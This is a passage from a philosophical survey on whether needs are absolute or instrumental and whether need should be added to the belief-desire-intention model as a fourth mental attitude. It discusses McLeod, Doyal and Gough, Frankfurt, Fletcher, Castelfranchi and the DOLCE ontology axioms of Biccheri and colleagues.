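Instrumentalists could say that "she needs calcium" is short for "she needs calcium to avoid harm", and avoiding harm is a goal that nearly everyone has. All needs would then be instrumental, and some would look absolute only because their goal is too obvious to mention. Wiggins's own wording suggests this reading, because he treats "I absolutely need x" as equivalent to "I instrumentally need x if I am to avoid being harmed".

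McLeod answers that a being without goals can be harmed. His example is plants, but human infants work just as well. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, finds it undeniable that newborn babies need nourishment, although they have no aims. The need doesn't depend on the parents' goals either, since an abandoned baby needs milk just as much. McLeod follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued that whether people want an organism to flourish affects what they will do for it, but not what it needs.

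The instrumentalist might reply that a baby's body has purposes even if the baby doesn't, since its lungs are for breathing. Biccheri adopts Cristiano Castelfranchi's term "pseudo-goals" for results that evolution has selected and no mind has to represent, such as photosynthesis in a plant. McLeod argues that if "goal" includes these, an absolutist can agree that everyone who needs something needs it for a goal. He still denies that needs exist because of such goals, since he thinks that what an organism needs explains what its organs are for. Whether or not he is right about that, pseudo-goals are not mental states, so a need that depended on one would not depend on the agent's mind.

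### People who give up the goal

The baby's need for milk shows that some needs don't depend on the goals of whoever has them. But an adult, who does have goals, might need food only because she wants to live, or wants something else that she has to be alive for. It would follow that a man who doesn't want food because he intends to starve himself to death doesn't need it. According to McLeod, Per-Erik Liss, who wrote about need in health care, accepted this conclusion.

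McLeod's own example is a hunger striker who knows that he needs food and will come to harm without it. His protest makes sense only because of this, since a hunger strike would be no sacrifice if refusing food removed the need for it.

This isn't decisive, because most hunger strikers would rather live. They risk their lives for something they want more, and an instrumentalist can say that they still need food to satisfy the desire to live, which they have overridden. Liss's man is a better test, since he has no such desire left. So is a patient who has become too depressed to want to eat or recover. On Liss's view, she needs less and less as her illness gets worse. Most people who looked after her would say that she needs food and treatment more than ever, even if neither would serve any goal she has.

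Some cases seem to favour Liss. For example, people may say that a man in the last days of a terminal illness no longer needs food. But the absolutist can explain this without mentioning the man's goals, because eating would no longer spare him any harm.

Flew's account avoids Liss's conclusion by allowing needs to depend on hypothetical desires. On this account, an incapacitated person needs whatever would serve the desires she would have if she were well. This gives the right answer about the depressed patient, but she doesn't actually have those desires. An instrumentalist who accepts this account has therefore given up the idea that a person's needs depend on her actual goals.

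McLeod also distinguishes what causes a need from what the need depends on. Suppose a scientist swallows poison as part of an experiment, wanting to end up in need of the antidote. Her goal caused the need, but once she has swallowed the poison, she needs the antidote whatever she wants, even if she loses interest in the experiment. By contrast, the man who needs a ticket because he wants to travel to Liverpool no longer needs it if he changes his mind about going.

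Similarly, a child needs water before she can want anything in particular, and McLeod denies that this need becomes a means to her goals once she has some. She may then also need water for a further goal, such as finishing a race, but the original need remains. He points out elsewhere that one thing can meet both kinds of need. For example, a house can give a man the shelter he needs absolutely and also let him start the family he has long hoped for.

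McLeod's answer works for adults' biological needs. It is less convincing for their other needs, because what harms an adult often depends on what she cares about. Losing the use of a finger is bad for anyone, but it may ruin a violinist's life. If harm to a person partly consists in damage to her goals, then avoiding harm depends more on goals than the case of the baby suggests.

### Needs that serve any goal

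Len Doyal and Ian Gough based *A Theory of Human Need* (1991) on this link between harm and goals. They define serious harm as being fundamentally disabled in the pursuit of one's own vision of the good. A woman who trains for the Olympics and fails to qualify may be miserable, but she is not seriously harmed in this sense, because she can try again or do something else. She would be if an untreated illness left her unable to pursue much of anything.

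They then ask what people must have to pursue goals at all, and conclude that there are two basic needs, physical health and autonomy. They use "autonomy" to mean the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it, which requires mental capacities and the upbringing and education that develop them. People must have some degree of both needs met to take part in the life of any society, whatever else they hope to achieve.

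Health and autonomy are very general, so Doyal and Gough add a list of eleven intermediate needs:

- nutritious food and clean water
- protective housing
- a safe working environment
- a safe physical environment
- appropriate health care
- security in childhood
- significant relationships with other people
- physical security
- economic security
- appropriate education
- safe birth control and childbearing

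The items on the list satisfy basic needs and are also goals in their own right, with satisfiers of their own. Clean water helps keep people healthy, and wells and pipes supply it. Each item describes a feature that satisfiers must have in every culture, without specifying which things have it. For example, everyone needs enough calories, but they can come from rice or bread.

A need can be both instrumental and universal. Instrumental needs usually vary with people's goals. A musician who gives up her instrument no longer needs to practise, but she still needs to be healthy, because whatever she takes up instead will require it too. In "A needs X for P", health can stand in for X whichever P she chooses. Health is therefore always needed *for* something, but everyone needs it because everyone has some goals.

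John Rawls's theory of justice relies on a similar idea. His "primary goods", such as liberty and income, are useful to people whatever their plans. McLeod notes, however, that Rawls assumes people want more rather than less of a primary good, whereas a need limits what will satisfy it. For example, people need to eat, but they also need to avoid overeating.

Not every goal requires health. A man whose only remaining goal is to die tonight does not need to be healthy for that. Doyal and Gough could reply that people need whatever keeps them *able* to pursue goals, including goals they don't currently have. But then the man's needs no longer depend on his actual goals, and the theory is close to absolutism. Biccheri describes it as genuinely instrumental, because Doyal and Gough treat "A needs X" as short for a claim that also states a goal, avoiding serious harm. McLeod cites them for the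 absolutist argument that certain biological needs must be met before a child can have any conscious goals. Both readings are defensible, since Doyal and Gough call needs "universalisable goals", and such a goal can be something nobody is actually aiming at. They remark that people in rich countries don't usually think about the harm they would suffer without food when they shop for it.

Relativists have challenged the universality of such lists. In *A Theory of Human Need*, which shares its title with the book, Soper observes that they object mainly to exact prescriptions of what would satisfy human needs, and less to the abstract claim that everyone needs to avoid serious physical or mental harm. On Soper's account, the intermediate needs are more open to the objection than health and autonomy are.

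### Needs that arise from desires

Harry Frankfurt discussed goals at the other extreme, which a person happens to have and others may not share. McLeod counts him as an instrumentalist, because Frankfurt thinks people need a thing only if it is "an indispensable condition for the attainment of a certain end". In "Necessity and Desire" (1984), Frankfurt calls a need volitional if it arises from something the person desires. He distinguishes volitional needs by whether the person is free to give up the desire. The man who wants a new suit for a party could presumably stop wanting it, and then he would no longer need the £200. Frankfurt thinks such a need has no better claim on other people's help than the desire behind it. He thinks a need does have a better claim if the person can't help having the desire and will suffer if it is frustrated.

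The smoker's need for a cigarette seems to be of that kind. She can't decide to stop craving nicotine, and going without it makes her wretched. Frankfurt's distinction explains why people hesitate to treat her need as a whim, even though it comes from a desire. This explanation doesn't require a separate attitude of needing, because she differs from the man with the suit in the kind of desire she has.

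Biccheri gives a more sympathetic example of an instrumental need that does harm if unmet. Maria, the mother awaiting heart surgery, needs a social worker for the sake of her children's well-being, so her need has the form "A needs X for P". Yet she will be harmed if nobody comes to look after them. Biccheri concludes that harm can't distinguish absolute needs from instrumental ones.

He is right about Wiggins's definition. If there is no realistic future in which Maria avoids harm without a social worker, then by that definition she needs one absolutely, even though she needs one for a goal. The definition picks out serious needs, and some of these come from goals. But this doesn't refute absolutism as McLeod defines it, because his test is whether the need would survive the loss of every relevant goal, and Maria's would not. If she stopped caring about her children, she would no longer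 need a social worker on her own account, and going without one would not harm her. The children would still need somebody to look after them, because their need doesn't depend on whether she cares about them.

### One concept and several kinds of necessity

Fletcher rejects both the claim that all needs are instrumental and the claim that "need" has a special absolute sense. He models his account on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's treatment of "must". On her view, "must" means in both "John must tell the truth" and "What goes up must come down" that something is true in every possibility that meets some standard. The standard is moral in the first sentence and physical in the second, and speakers usually rely on context to show which standard they mean.

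Fletcher thinks "needs" works the same way. "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" means that she has that many in every possibility where she wins and everyone follows the election rules. "Blatter needs to be punished" means that he is punished in every possibility that meets the moral standard. As evidence, Fletcher points out that it would be odd to say Hillary must have water but doesn't need it.

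The wording of a sentence doesn't show which kind of necessity it involves. "Hillary needs water" may be true because she is badly dehydrated, because a dystopian government makes citizens carry water, or because it is time to water her prize plants. Fletcher thinks these cases differ only in what the water is necessary for, and that "needs" doesn't change its meaning between them the way "bank" does between rivers and money.

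This handles the case of the man and his suit, since he needs £200 by one standard but not by another. For needs like the dehydrated woman's, Fletcher favours a standard of avoiding harm, where any harm counts. He imagines Felipe, who is flourishing but has an illness that will leave him in moderate pain for long periods unless he has a transplant. Felipe would survive without the transplant and could still run his own life. He still seems to need it, so survival and the bare ability to act are too low a standard.

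Fletcher leaves open whether need in this sense is instrumental need with avoiding harm as the goal. McLeod's argument suggests it isn't, because avoiding harm can be a standard without being anyone's goal.

A drawback of Fletcher's uniform account of the word is that, as he acknowledges, it makes "Hillary needs 2+2 to equal 4" true, since 2+2 equals 4 in every possibility. It is also unclear whether Blatter *has* a need for punishment. Colton says of a similar case that an employee may need firing, though being fired is not one of his needs. Fletcher has probably explained what the sentences have in common, but he doesn't offer a theory of what it is for a person to have a need, which is what the question about attitudes concerns.

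### What this implies for an attitude of need

If needs depend on the agent's own goals, they can be explained without a new mental attitude. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that someone has a motivating reason to act when she has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. McLeod compares this with instrumentalism, on which someone has a need when there is a goal and a fact about what it requires. The traveller's goal of reaching the city is a mental state, but the fact that he can't get there without transport is not. If he knows that fact, he also has a belief, and he may adopt finding a bus as a goal.

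If absolutism is true, some needs can't be defined in terms of a person's goals. If the depressed patient needs food although none of her goals requires it, she would need it whatever goals she had. That is a problem for anyone who wants to define all needs in terms of the other attitudes. But it doesn't support a distinct attitude of need, because her need for food, like Paul's need for iron, is a fact about her body.

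Doyal and Gough's basic needs can be treated either way. If they depend on a person's actual goals, the recipe covers them, whatever those goals are. If they depend only on her capacity to have goals, she can need health and autonomy even when none of her goals requires them. Fletcher's account is compatible with both views because it leaves open what a needed thing is necessary for.

Showing that some needs are absolute therefore does little to support the view that need is an attitude. Biccheri and Ferrario, who hold that view, set absolute needs aside and confine their proposal to instrumental ones. Instrumental needs involve a goal of the agent's, which also makes them the easiest to explain without a separate attitude.

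## Is a need an instrumental goal that the agent has adopted?

If a traveller who needs a bus sets out to find one, finding a bus is an instrumental goal of his. Perhaps his need is just that goal. Needing would then be a state of mind, but one that the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model already includes.

Biccheri and Ferrario took the view that a need is an adopted instrumental goal in 2019, a year before their paper with Porello, which lists need separately from beliefs, desires and intentions. They started from a schema that Cristiano Castelfranchi published in 1998 as part of an account of what it is to feel a need.

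### Castelfranchi's schema

Castelfranchi's notion of a goal comes from control theory, the study of self-regulating systems such as thermostats. A goal is a representation of how things should be. The agent compares it with how things are and looks for something to do if the two don't match. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) recalls an old example from the psychology of planning, in which a man hammering a nail compares the nail he sees with his mental image of it driven into the wall.

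The schema for needing something, as Biccheri and Ferrario report it, has four lines:

1. X has a goal, p.
2. Reaching p requires q, which may be an action, a situation or a resource. This makes q a potential sub-goal.
3. X lacks q.
4. So X cannot achieve p.

Suppose a driver wants to drive home, which requires fuel, but her tank is empty, so she can't. The third line of the schema excludes requirements that she has already met. With a full tank, the journey would still require fuel, but on this schema she wouldn't need any. The schema covers only instrumental needs, so someone can accept it without holding that all needs are instrumental.

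Only the first line describes a state of the driver's mind. The second and third are about the car and the road, and she may be wrong about either. She may need fuel and not believe it because her gauge has stuck at "full", or believe she needs fuel when she has plenty because it has stuck at "empty". The word "potential" in the second line also matters, because she could make getting fuel her goal but has the need whether or not she does.

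### What it takes to feel a need

Castelfranchi (2011), in *For a ‘Cognitive Anatomy’ of Human Emotions*, separates having a need from feeling it. He points out that people speak of feeling a need or a desire, but not of feeling an intention, a plan or an aim. He explains that the words "need" and "desire" suggest sensations. Desiring a meal, in his sense, partly means imagining its taste and enjoying that. A felt need involves pain or unease. Someone who intends to eat may have either sensation or neither, because the notion of an intention doesn't specify how the person pictures the result.

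The sensation isn't enough, since an ache in the stomach is not yet about anything. Castelfranchi says that feeling the need *for* something also takes a belief about what one needs and a belief about where the sensation comes from. He works out the pattern in most detail for fear. A man expects something bad, trembles, notices the trembling, and attributes it to what he expects. The expectation alone isn't fear, and the trembling is a tremor *of fear* only if he makes that attribution. Hunger seems to fit the same pattern. The driver's stomach feels hollow, and she attributes this to not having eaten since the morning.

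He thinks expectations are also involved, and he uses the word to mean more than predictions. The driver predicts that a meal would settle her stomach, wants it to, and is waiting to find out whether it does.

Castelfranchi holds that only a creature with a body can feel a need, because feeling one requires noticing and interpreting a signal from the body. An official who reads in a file that a family has no heating can work out what the family needs, but he doesn't feel that need.

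McLeod's view that thirst is a symptom of a need is close to Castelfranchi's. Castelfranchi agrees that people cannot feel a goal itself, only a sensation that goes with having it. They differ mainly over whether to call the combination of sensation and belief "feeling a need".

Castelfranchi's explanation doesn't fully fit the way people talk about needs. People say they feel the need to apologise, or to straighten a picture, without any obvious bodily signal. He concedes that his claim is probably too strong, because speakers also use "feel" metaphorically. His account also has difficulty with newborn babies. A hungry newborn has the sensation but presumably no beliefs about milk, so on this account she feels discomfort but not the need for milk. Castelfranchi could reply that felt needs have simpler and richer forms, as he says emotions do.

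According to Biccheri and Ferrario, Castelfranchi also believes that anyone who feels a need simultaneously feels a desire for something that would satisfy it. That is doubtful if desires have to be pleasant. A patient recovering from an operation may feel weak, know that lack of food is the cause, and still find the thought of eating revolting. She feels a need for food, and may even ask for some, but she takes no pleasure in the prospect.

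None of this shows that needing is a distinct attitude. Intention is the strongest candidate for an attitude besides belief and desire, and people can't feel it at all, so being able to feel a state can hardly be what makes it an attitude.

### Gina goes to the seaside

Biccheri and Ferrario use the example of a day at the beach to study where needs come into a decision. The table shows Gina's decision from her first wish to the point where she is nearly ready to act.

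| What Gina does | What she then has | Beliefs she relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks of going to the seaside | A desire | None in particular |
| Settles on Saturday at Villasimius, in Sardinia | A goal | It will be sunny there, she will be free, and it is the best thing she can do for herself |
| Commits herself and begins to plan | An intention to go | Villasimius can be reached by bus or by car |
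| Chooses the car over the bus | A need to take the car, which becomes an instrumental goal and then an intention | The bus would take too long for her to enjoy the day |
| Chooses a lift from friends over a hired car and driver | A need to ask a friend, which becomes an instrumental goal and then an intention | She has no car and no licence, and a driver would be expensive and less fun |

Gina then picks a friend to ask. The cycle repeats until she believes she has everything she needs.

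Biccheri and Ferrario class needs with desires and goals, as states that motivate the agent, because people must get what they need before they can get what they are aiming for. They prefer the term "instrumental goal" to "means" because it shows how needs structure the steps of a decision. On this model, a need is therefore an attitude, but not an additional one, because goals already count as attitudes.

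Beliefs affect every stage after the first. The forecast helps turn Gina's desire into a goal. Her beliefs about transport supply the options, and other beliefs rank them. If she had thought the bus took twenty minutes, she would have ended up "needing" the bus, with the same desire and goal. Beliefs can also rule out a satisfier. Maria, the single mother awaiting surgery, knows she has no husband, so she can't plan on one looking after the children.

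It is less clear when in this sequence Gina has the need. Biccheri and Ferrario say that needs *are* instrumental goals, but also that a need *becomes* an instrumental goal once the agent has made her choice. If it becomes one, it must have been something else before. They also say that, as far as knowledge goes, a need is the outcome of an inference, which in Gina's case is presumably the belief that she had better go by car. So "need" could refer to what the trip requires, to Gina's belief about what it requires, or to the goal she adopts because of that belief. These are different things, because she could be mistaken about what the trip requires, or she could have the belief but be unwilling to adopt the goal.

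### Goals that nobody desires

In the standard BDI model, a goal is a desire that the agent has selected, and Gina's trip begins that way. But people often need things for goals they don't desire. A man who has to file a tax return needs last year's receipts, even though he doesn't want to file it.

Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007), in *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, describe how beliefs turn a desire into an intention. According to *The role of goals in belief selection*, they distinguish several types of belief by their role in this process, including motivating beliefs and assessment beliefs. Assessment beliefs bear on whether a goal is worth keeping. For example, a person will not form an intention to do something she thinks is impossible or will happen without her.

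In *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, Castelfranchi denies that an intention has to originate in a desire. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, he calls desires just one kind of goal and criticises BDI for using "desire" as if it meant "goal". Desires, he says, come from within and are usually pleasant, whereas duties and norms come from other people, and a person adopts them as goals without having to like them.

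Castelfranchi's view that a goal need not be a desire helps anyone who wants to reduce needs to goals. On this view, a visit to the dentist can be someone's goal, adopted as a means to healthy teeth, even if she doesn't desire it. If every goal were a desire, critics could object that she needs the visit without desiring it. That objection has some force only against people who use "desire" so broadly that it covers whatever moves a person to act, and they can answer that she does desire the visit in this broad sense.

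### Needs that nobody has adopted

Suppose the beach at Villasimius admits only visitors who have booked, and Gina doesn't know this. She needs a booking, and like the would-be musician who thought talent was enough, she seems to have an instrumental need without knowing it. Castelfranchi's schema gives that result, because her goal requires a booking and she doesn't have one. On Biccheri and Ferrario's model she has no such need, because she has no belief about bookings and hasn't chosen to get one.

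The opposite mistake is equally a problem for the model. If Gina wrongly thinks that the beach requires a booking and sets out to get one, the model implies that she needs one, although she could have walked straight in. Biccheri and Ferrario accept that people can be wrong about their own needs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that she has a need whenever she adopts what she believes is the means to her goal.

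They could answer that they are describing only recognised needs, the ones that affect what a person does. But a person can recognise a need and refuse to act on it. A man wants his sister to come to his wedding, and she will come only if he apologises for something he said at Christmas. He knows this but refuses. He needs to apologise if she is to be there, and he would probably admit it, but apologising isn't a goal he has selected.

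Castelfranchi's wider notion of a goal helps somewhat, because he denies that people have to pursue all their goals. If the man is torn, apologising may be a goal of his that is outweighed by his pride. If he feels no inclination to apologise at all, this explanation doesn't work. But he still has the goal of having her at the wedding and a belief about what it would take, and these are enough to explain his situation, including why a friend might tell him to apologise or stop hoping. So the case counts against equating his need with an instrumental goal, but not against explaining it with the ordinary BDI attitudes.

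Needs can also conflict in a way that adopted goals shouldn't. Biccheri and Ferrario say that the goals an agent selects, unlike her desires, have to be consistent with one another. But a student may need to work nights to pay her fees and need to sleep at night to pass her exams. Both are necessary for her degree, and she knows she can't do both. If each need were a selected goal, she would have selected two goals she knows are incompatible. It is more natural to say that she has two needs and hasn't found a way to meet them both. A defender of the model could say that she only has two candidate goals, but that is Castelfranchi's "potential sub-goal" again, and it gives up the claim that she must have adopted what she needs.

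The reduction works better for needs that the agent can do nothing to meet. Gina needs good weather but can't bring it about. On Castelfranchi's account, she can still have it as a goal, and he uses a sunny day as an example of something people can only wait and hope for. She can't intend it, because an intention has to concern something that the agent believes is up to her. Similarly, a patient who needs a transplant when no organ is available can't intend to get one, but he can have it as a goal and keep hoping for it.

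On Biccheri and Ferrario's narrower account, the agent chooses which satisfier to try to achieve, and nobody can try to achieve good weather. They do say that when the agent fails to reach a satisfier, the need goes unsatisfied and her expectations about the goal end in frustration. But trying and failing is different from being unable to try, and only Castelfranchi's broader notion of a goal covers both.

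### Needing the car when the bus would do

In the seaside example, Gina needs to take the car because she has chosen it over the bus. A friend who knew the timetable might tell her that she doesn't need a car, since there is a bus. Gina could not answer this by saying that she has chosen the car.

A better answer would be that the bus takes too long. But this adds detail to her goal. She wants to spend a full day at the beach, not just get there, and the bus won't allow that. If that is her goal, she already needs a car, or something equally fast, even though she hasn't chosen anything yet.

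Choosing between equally good options doesn't seem to create a need by itself. Suppose two of Gina's friends, Anna and Marco, could each drive her on Saturday. If Gina decides to ask Anna, that doesn't mean she needs Anna to drive her, because Marco would do just as well. But if Anna agrees and Marco then goes away for the weekend, Gina does need Anna. Her choice contributed to this, because she didn't arrange a ride with Marco while she could. Still, she needs Anna because nobody else is left to drive her, and she would need Anna just as much if Marco had gone away before she chose.

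Many needs involve no alternatives from the start. For example, someone who wants to drive lawfully on public roads needs a licence. Biccheri and Ferrario claim only that some goals have several satisfiers, so they could treat the licence as a choice from a list of one. That is consistent, but then choosing adds nothing in the cases where "need" fits best.

The difficulty seems to arise because Biccheri and Ferrario describe what people need in two incompatible ways. They say that an agent can't reach her aim without what she needs, which would make it a *necessary* condition for the aim. But they define satisfiers as states that bring about the aim whenever they obtain, which would make each one a *sufficient* condition. With the rest of the plan in place, taking the car is sufficient for getting to the beach but not necessary. Having a licence is necessary for driving there lawfully but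 not sufficient, since a licence doesn't provide a car. The licence would therefore not be a satisfier under their definition.

They anticipate part of this objection. Following Castelfranchi, they trace the necessity of needs to the unpleasant feelings that go with them, such as thirst, and not to logical necessity, on which something is necessary if it could not be otherwise. They add that satisfiers are limited and take effort to get, and that people want to avoid the frustration of missing their goals. These are plausible reasons why some needs feel urgent. But Gina has no bodily urge for a car, and most people have none for a driving licence. People also want to avoid frustration whatever their goal is, whether or not there is another way to reach it. So neither unpleasant feelings nor the wish to avoid frustration explains the difference between needing a licence and merely preferring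 the car.

A better version of the model would put the need before the choice. Gina needs some way of reaching Villasimius in time to enjoy the day, and she chooses the car to meet that need. This keeps the need distinct from its satisfier and preserves most of what Biccheri and Ferrario wanted, including the cycle in which each choice creates further needs, since going by car means that Gina needs someone to drive. On this version, though, the need is what her existing goal requires, and she adopts the instrumental goal in response to it, so the need isn't itself the instrumental goal.

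### Taking a need apart

Even if a felt need contains a goal, some beliefs and a sensation, it could still be a state in its own right. Castelfranchi gives this view some support. He includes need, along with expectation and trust, among the mental states that can be broken down into simpler ones, but he insists that breaking a state down is different from reducing it to its parts. He compares the side of a square, which is just a line segment but counts as a side only because it belongs to the square.

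His most developed example is expectation, which combines a prediction with a goal. Suppose it rains on Saturday. If Gina had predicted sun but didn't care about it, she will be surprised but not upset. If she wanted sun but never thought it likely, she will be frustrated. If she wanted sun and was sure of it, she will be disappointed, which he argues is worse than plain frustration. The combination therefore has an effect that neither part has alone.

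To apply this argument to need, we would have to find an effect that belongs to needing in the same way. The best candidate in Castelfranchi's account is that a stronger unpleasant sensation makes the goal of getting the needed thing more compelling. He points out that people don't usually weigh their goals like this. Someone deciding between two jobs thinks about pay and hours, whereas someone who is very thirsty doesn't have to think about why water matters. But a craving for a cigarette has the same effect on a smoker. The effect shows that a felt goal differs from one that the person has only reasoned her way to, but it doesn't distinguish needing a thing from badly wanting it. It is also absent from instrumental needs that nobody feels, such as Gina's need for a lift.

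How much the reduction shows also depends on which attitudes we already count as basic. Castelfranchi denies that intention is one of them. In his view, an intention is a goal that the agent has judged possible and up to her, chosen over its rivals, made consistent with her other intentions, and set aside time or money for. Desires, needs and intentions are then all kinds of goal, and the basic states are beliefs and goals. If need doesn't count as basic because it is a kind of goal, then desire and intention don't either.

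Someone who prefers a longer list could therefore give need the same standing as desire. Biccheri does this in his 2021 doctoral thesis, where he characterises needs as a kind of mental attitude and adds them to the BDI model. But BDI separates desire and intention because they play different roles in an agent's planning, and it is hard to find such a difference between a need that Gina has adopted and any other instrumental goal. Once she has decided to get a lift, she looks for ways to get one, drops options that clash with it, and stops when she has one. She would do the same if she simply preferred a lift and the bus would have done just as well.

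## How can need be added to belief, desire and intention as a fourth attitude?

The 2019 model treats a need as one kind of goal, which makes a separate attitude unnecessary. A year later, Biccheri and colleagues proposed that people have states of need alongside their beliefs, desires and intentions. They expressed this proposal in DOLCE, a general-purpose formal ontology. DOLCE's categories follow common sense more than physics and cover minds and institutions as well as physical things, so it suits a public office that has to record what citizens need.

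DOLCE separates objects, such as a person or a bus, from events, which unfold over time. Its events include states, such as sitting in a chair. It also contains concepts, which classify other things. For example, the concept of a student classifies everyone enrolled at a university.

### What a state of need is about

Most work on BDI treats the content of an attitude as a proposition, something that can be true or false. Biccheri and colleagues find this awkward, because an agent who carries out a plan brings about events, such as a journey or a payment. They also complain that researchers have worked much more on reasoning with attitudes than on explaining what attitudes are about. To explain this, they borrow from philosophy the view that a mental state can be about something in two ways. It is *about₁* its content, which they take to be a concept, and *about₂* an event that falls under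 that concept.

Their example is child benefit, which some countries pay automatically to new parents. An official document describes what counts as providing the benefit, and this description defines a concept. At 3.52 pm on 14 April 2020, Giovanni, who works in the office that provides it, sends a payment to Lucia's bank account. His payment fits the description, so it falls under the concept. If Lucia needs the benefit, her state of need is about₁ the concept of the office providing a child benefit and about₂ an event such as Giovanni's payment.

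The two relations correspond to Gottlob Frege's distinction between the sense of an expression and its reference. "The best trotter of all time" refers to one horse because of what the phrase means. "The king of Italy" still has a meaning, although it no longer refers to anybody. Similarly, Lucia's need keeps its content even if the office never pays her.

On this theory, being the object of a mental state is a role, like being a student. A woman is a student only because of her relation to a university, and she can stop being one without ceasing to exist. Likewise, Giovanni's payment is the object of Lucia's need only because her need is about₂ it. "The needed payment" is therefore the payment he makes, not an extra entity.

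The same event can also fall under several concepts. If Giovanni owed Lucia money, his transfer might count as paying off a debt to a friend. This helps with Wiggins's argument that a person's needs don't depend on how she thinks of what she needs. The thirsty man who takes H2O for rat poison could be in a state of need that is about₁ drinking water but not about₁ drinking H2O. Since every drink of water is a drink of H2O, his state would still be about₂ drinks of H2O. Biccheri and colleagues don't draw this consequence, but it supports their theory because it explains why both descriptions of him seem right.

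The child-benefit example needs tightening. If the content of Lucia's need is "the office providing a child benefit", her need is also about₂ a payment to some other mother, because that payment falls under the same concept. The content has to be something more like "the office paying Lucia a child benefit".

A harder problem is that concepts in DOLCE are social, meaning that a community of agents accepts them and defines them in language. This works well for an office, because Lucia and the official can have the same concept in mind. But Biccheri and colleagues also say that a newborn has needs for food, personal autonomy and freedom, and they count these among the needs that involve a mental state of needing. A hungry baby presumably has some mental state, but it is hard to believe that she has one directed at the concept of personal autonomy.

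### The axioms for mental states

Six axioms describe mental states in general. In the table, MS stands for a mental state, ST for a state, C for a concept and T for a time. APO is DOLCE's "agentive physical object", such as a person, and pc(y, x, t) means that y takes part in x at time t. The arrow means "if … then", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and".

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
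| a1 | MS(x) → ST(x) | Every mental state is a state, which DOLCE counts as a kind of event. |
| a2 | MS(x) → ∃y∃t (APO(y) ∧ pc(y, x, t)) | Every mental state has an agent who takes part in it. |
| a3 | MS(x) ∧ APO(x₁) ∧ APO(x₂) ∧ pc(x₁, x, t) ∧ pc(x₂, x, t′) → x₁ = x₂ | No two agents share a mental state. |
| a4 | about₁(x, y, t) → MS(x) ∧ C(y) ∧ T(t) | Only mental states are about₁ anything, and they are about₁ concepts, at a time. |
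| a5 | MS(x) → ∃y∃t about₁(x, y, t) | Every mental state is about₁ some concept. |
| a6 | about₁(x, y, t) ∧ about₁(x, y′, t′) → y = y′ | No mental state is ever about₁ more than one concept. |

Every state of need belongs to exactly one agent, by a2 and a3. If two parents both need childcare for their son, they have two states of need with the same content. A family or a charity is not a physical object, so it apparently can't be in a state of need, although its members can.

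Under axiom a6, a state of need can't change its content. When a traveller goes from needing some way into the city to needing the last train, one state ends and another begins. Biccheri and colleagues adopted this axiom to avoid the difficult question in cognitive science of whether the inner structure of a mental state mirrors the logical structure of its content.

Axiom a5 matters most for the dispute about needs. Before Paul saw his doctor, nothing in his mind was about iron, so by a5 he was not in a state of need for iron, though he needed it badly. The axioms can therefore describe people who are aware of a need in some way, but they can't explain in general what it is to need something.

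### How need enters

The next definitions introduce the object of a mental state and the separate attitudes. Here cf(y, z, t) means that z falls under the concept y at time t, and the double arrow means "if and only if".

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | about₂(x, z, t) ↔ MS(x) ∧ T(t) ∧ ∃y (about₁(x, y, t) ∧ cf(y, z, t)) | A mental state is about₂ whatever falls under its content. |
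| d2 | intCon(y, t) ↔ ∃x about₁(x, y, t) | An intentional content is a concept that some mental state is about₁. |
| d3 | intObj(z, t) ↔ ∃x∃y (about₁(x, y, t) ∧ about₂(x, z, t)) | An intentional object is a thing that some mental state is about₂. |
| d4 | des(i, y, t) ↔ ∃x (DS(x) ∧ pc(i, x, t) ∧ about₁(x, y, t)) | Agent i desires y if i is in a state of desire about₁ y. |
| d5 | need₀(i, y, t) ↔ ∃x (NS(x) ∧ pc(i, x, t) ∧ about₁(x, y, t)) | Agent i needs₀ y if i is in a state of need about₁ y. |

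States of belief, desire, intention and need (BS, DS, IS and NS) are all mental states, and Biccheri and colleagues make the four types disjoint, so no state belongs to two of them. A person can still need and desire the same thing. If the driver needs and desires lunch, she is in two states, one of each type, with the same content. Someone who doubts that need is an attitude would count only one mental state, her desire, and would attribute her need to her empty stomach.

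The definitions of desiring and needing are identical except that one mentions DS and the other NS, and the definition of a goal, d6, treats the two alike. Swapping the labels "desire" and "need" throughout a1 to d6 would leave the theory unchanged. So these axioms don't explain what makes a state a need rather than a desire.

### The case for keeping needs and desires apart

Biccheri and colleagues say it is "quite well established in the literature" that needs are separate from the other three attitudes, but they cite nobody at that point. A year earlier, Biccheri and Ferrario had reported McLeod's denial that needs are mental states, then moved on with "let's assume that needs are mental attitudes".

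Philosophers commonly hold that needs differ from desires. The claim that needs are mental states is much more controversial, and the usual arguments for separating needs from desires count against it. Wiggins separates them on the ground that needs depend more on how the world is than on people's thoughts. Biccheri and Ferrario illustrate the separation with coma patients, who are unaware of the drugs they need.

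In his thesis, Biccheri relies on this discussion to put needs and desires in separate classes. But he also drops absolute needs from the model, because he has come to think they are not mental attitudes. The coma patient's need for her drug is clearly an absolute need, so her case can't show that *states* of need differ from *states* of desire, because she is in neither. To support the distinction, he would have to find someone who is in a state of need about something without desiring it, and show that this state isn't merely a belief about what the person requires.

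His second ground, which comes from Castelfranchi, is that desires are pleasant to have, whereas people think of a need negatively, as something without which they will fail to get what they want. But that negative thought has the form of a belief. Someone who thinks "without a visa I can't go" believes something about visas, and this belief, together with a desire to go, could explain why they apply for one.

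Biccheri and colleagues acknowledge that their view assumes a difference between a state of need and a state of desire. In a footnote, they leave it to cognitive science to discover what the difference is, because they want people with different theories of the mind to be able to use the ontology. This policy is sensible for a database designer, who may have good administrative reasons to store needs and desires separately, but it gives no reason to think that the mind does so.

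They also implemented the ontology and tested it for consistency. Consistency means that the theory can include states of need without contradiction, but it would still be consistent if one added states of whim, disjoint from the other four and with a definition just like d5.

### Can a hungry and tired person have a goal?

With d6, needs acquire a job that beliefs don't have, because an agent's goals come from her needs as well as from her desires. In symbols, with ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

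> goal(i, y, t) ↔ (des(i, y, t) ∨ need₀(i, y, t)) ∧ ¬∃w [(des(i, w, t) ∨ need₀(i, w, t)) ∧ ¬∃z (cf(y, z, t) ∧ cf(w, z, t))]

An agent has y as a goal if she desires or needs y and has no other desire or need that is incompatible with it. Two contents are incompatible if no event falls under both. Merely possible events count, since DOLCE's domain includes them.

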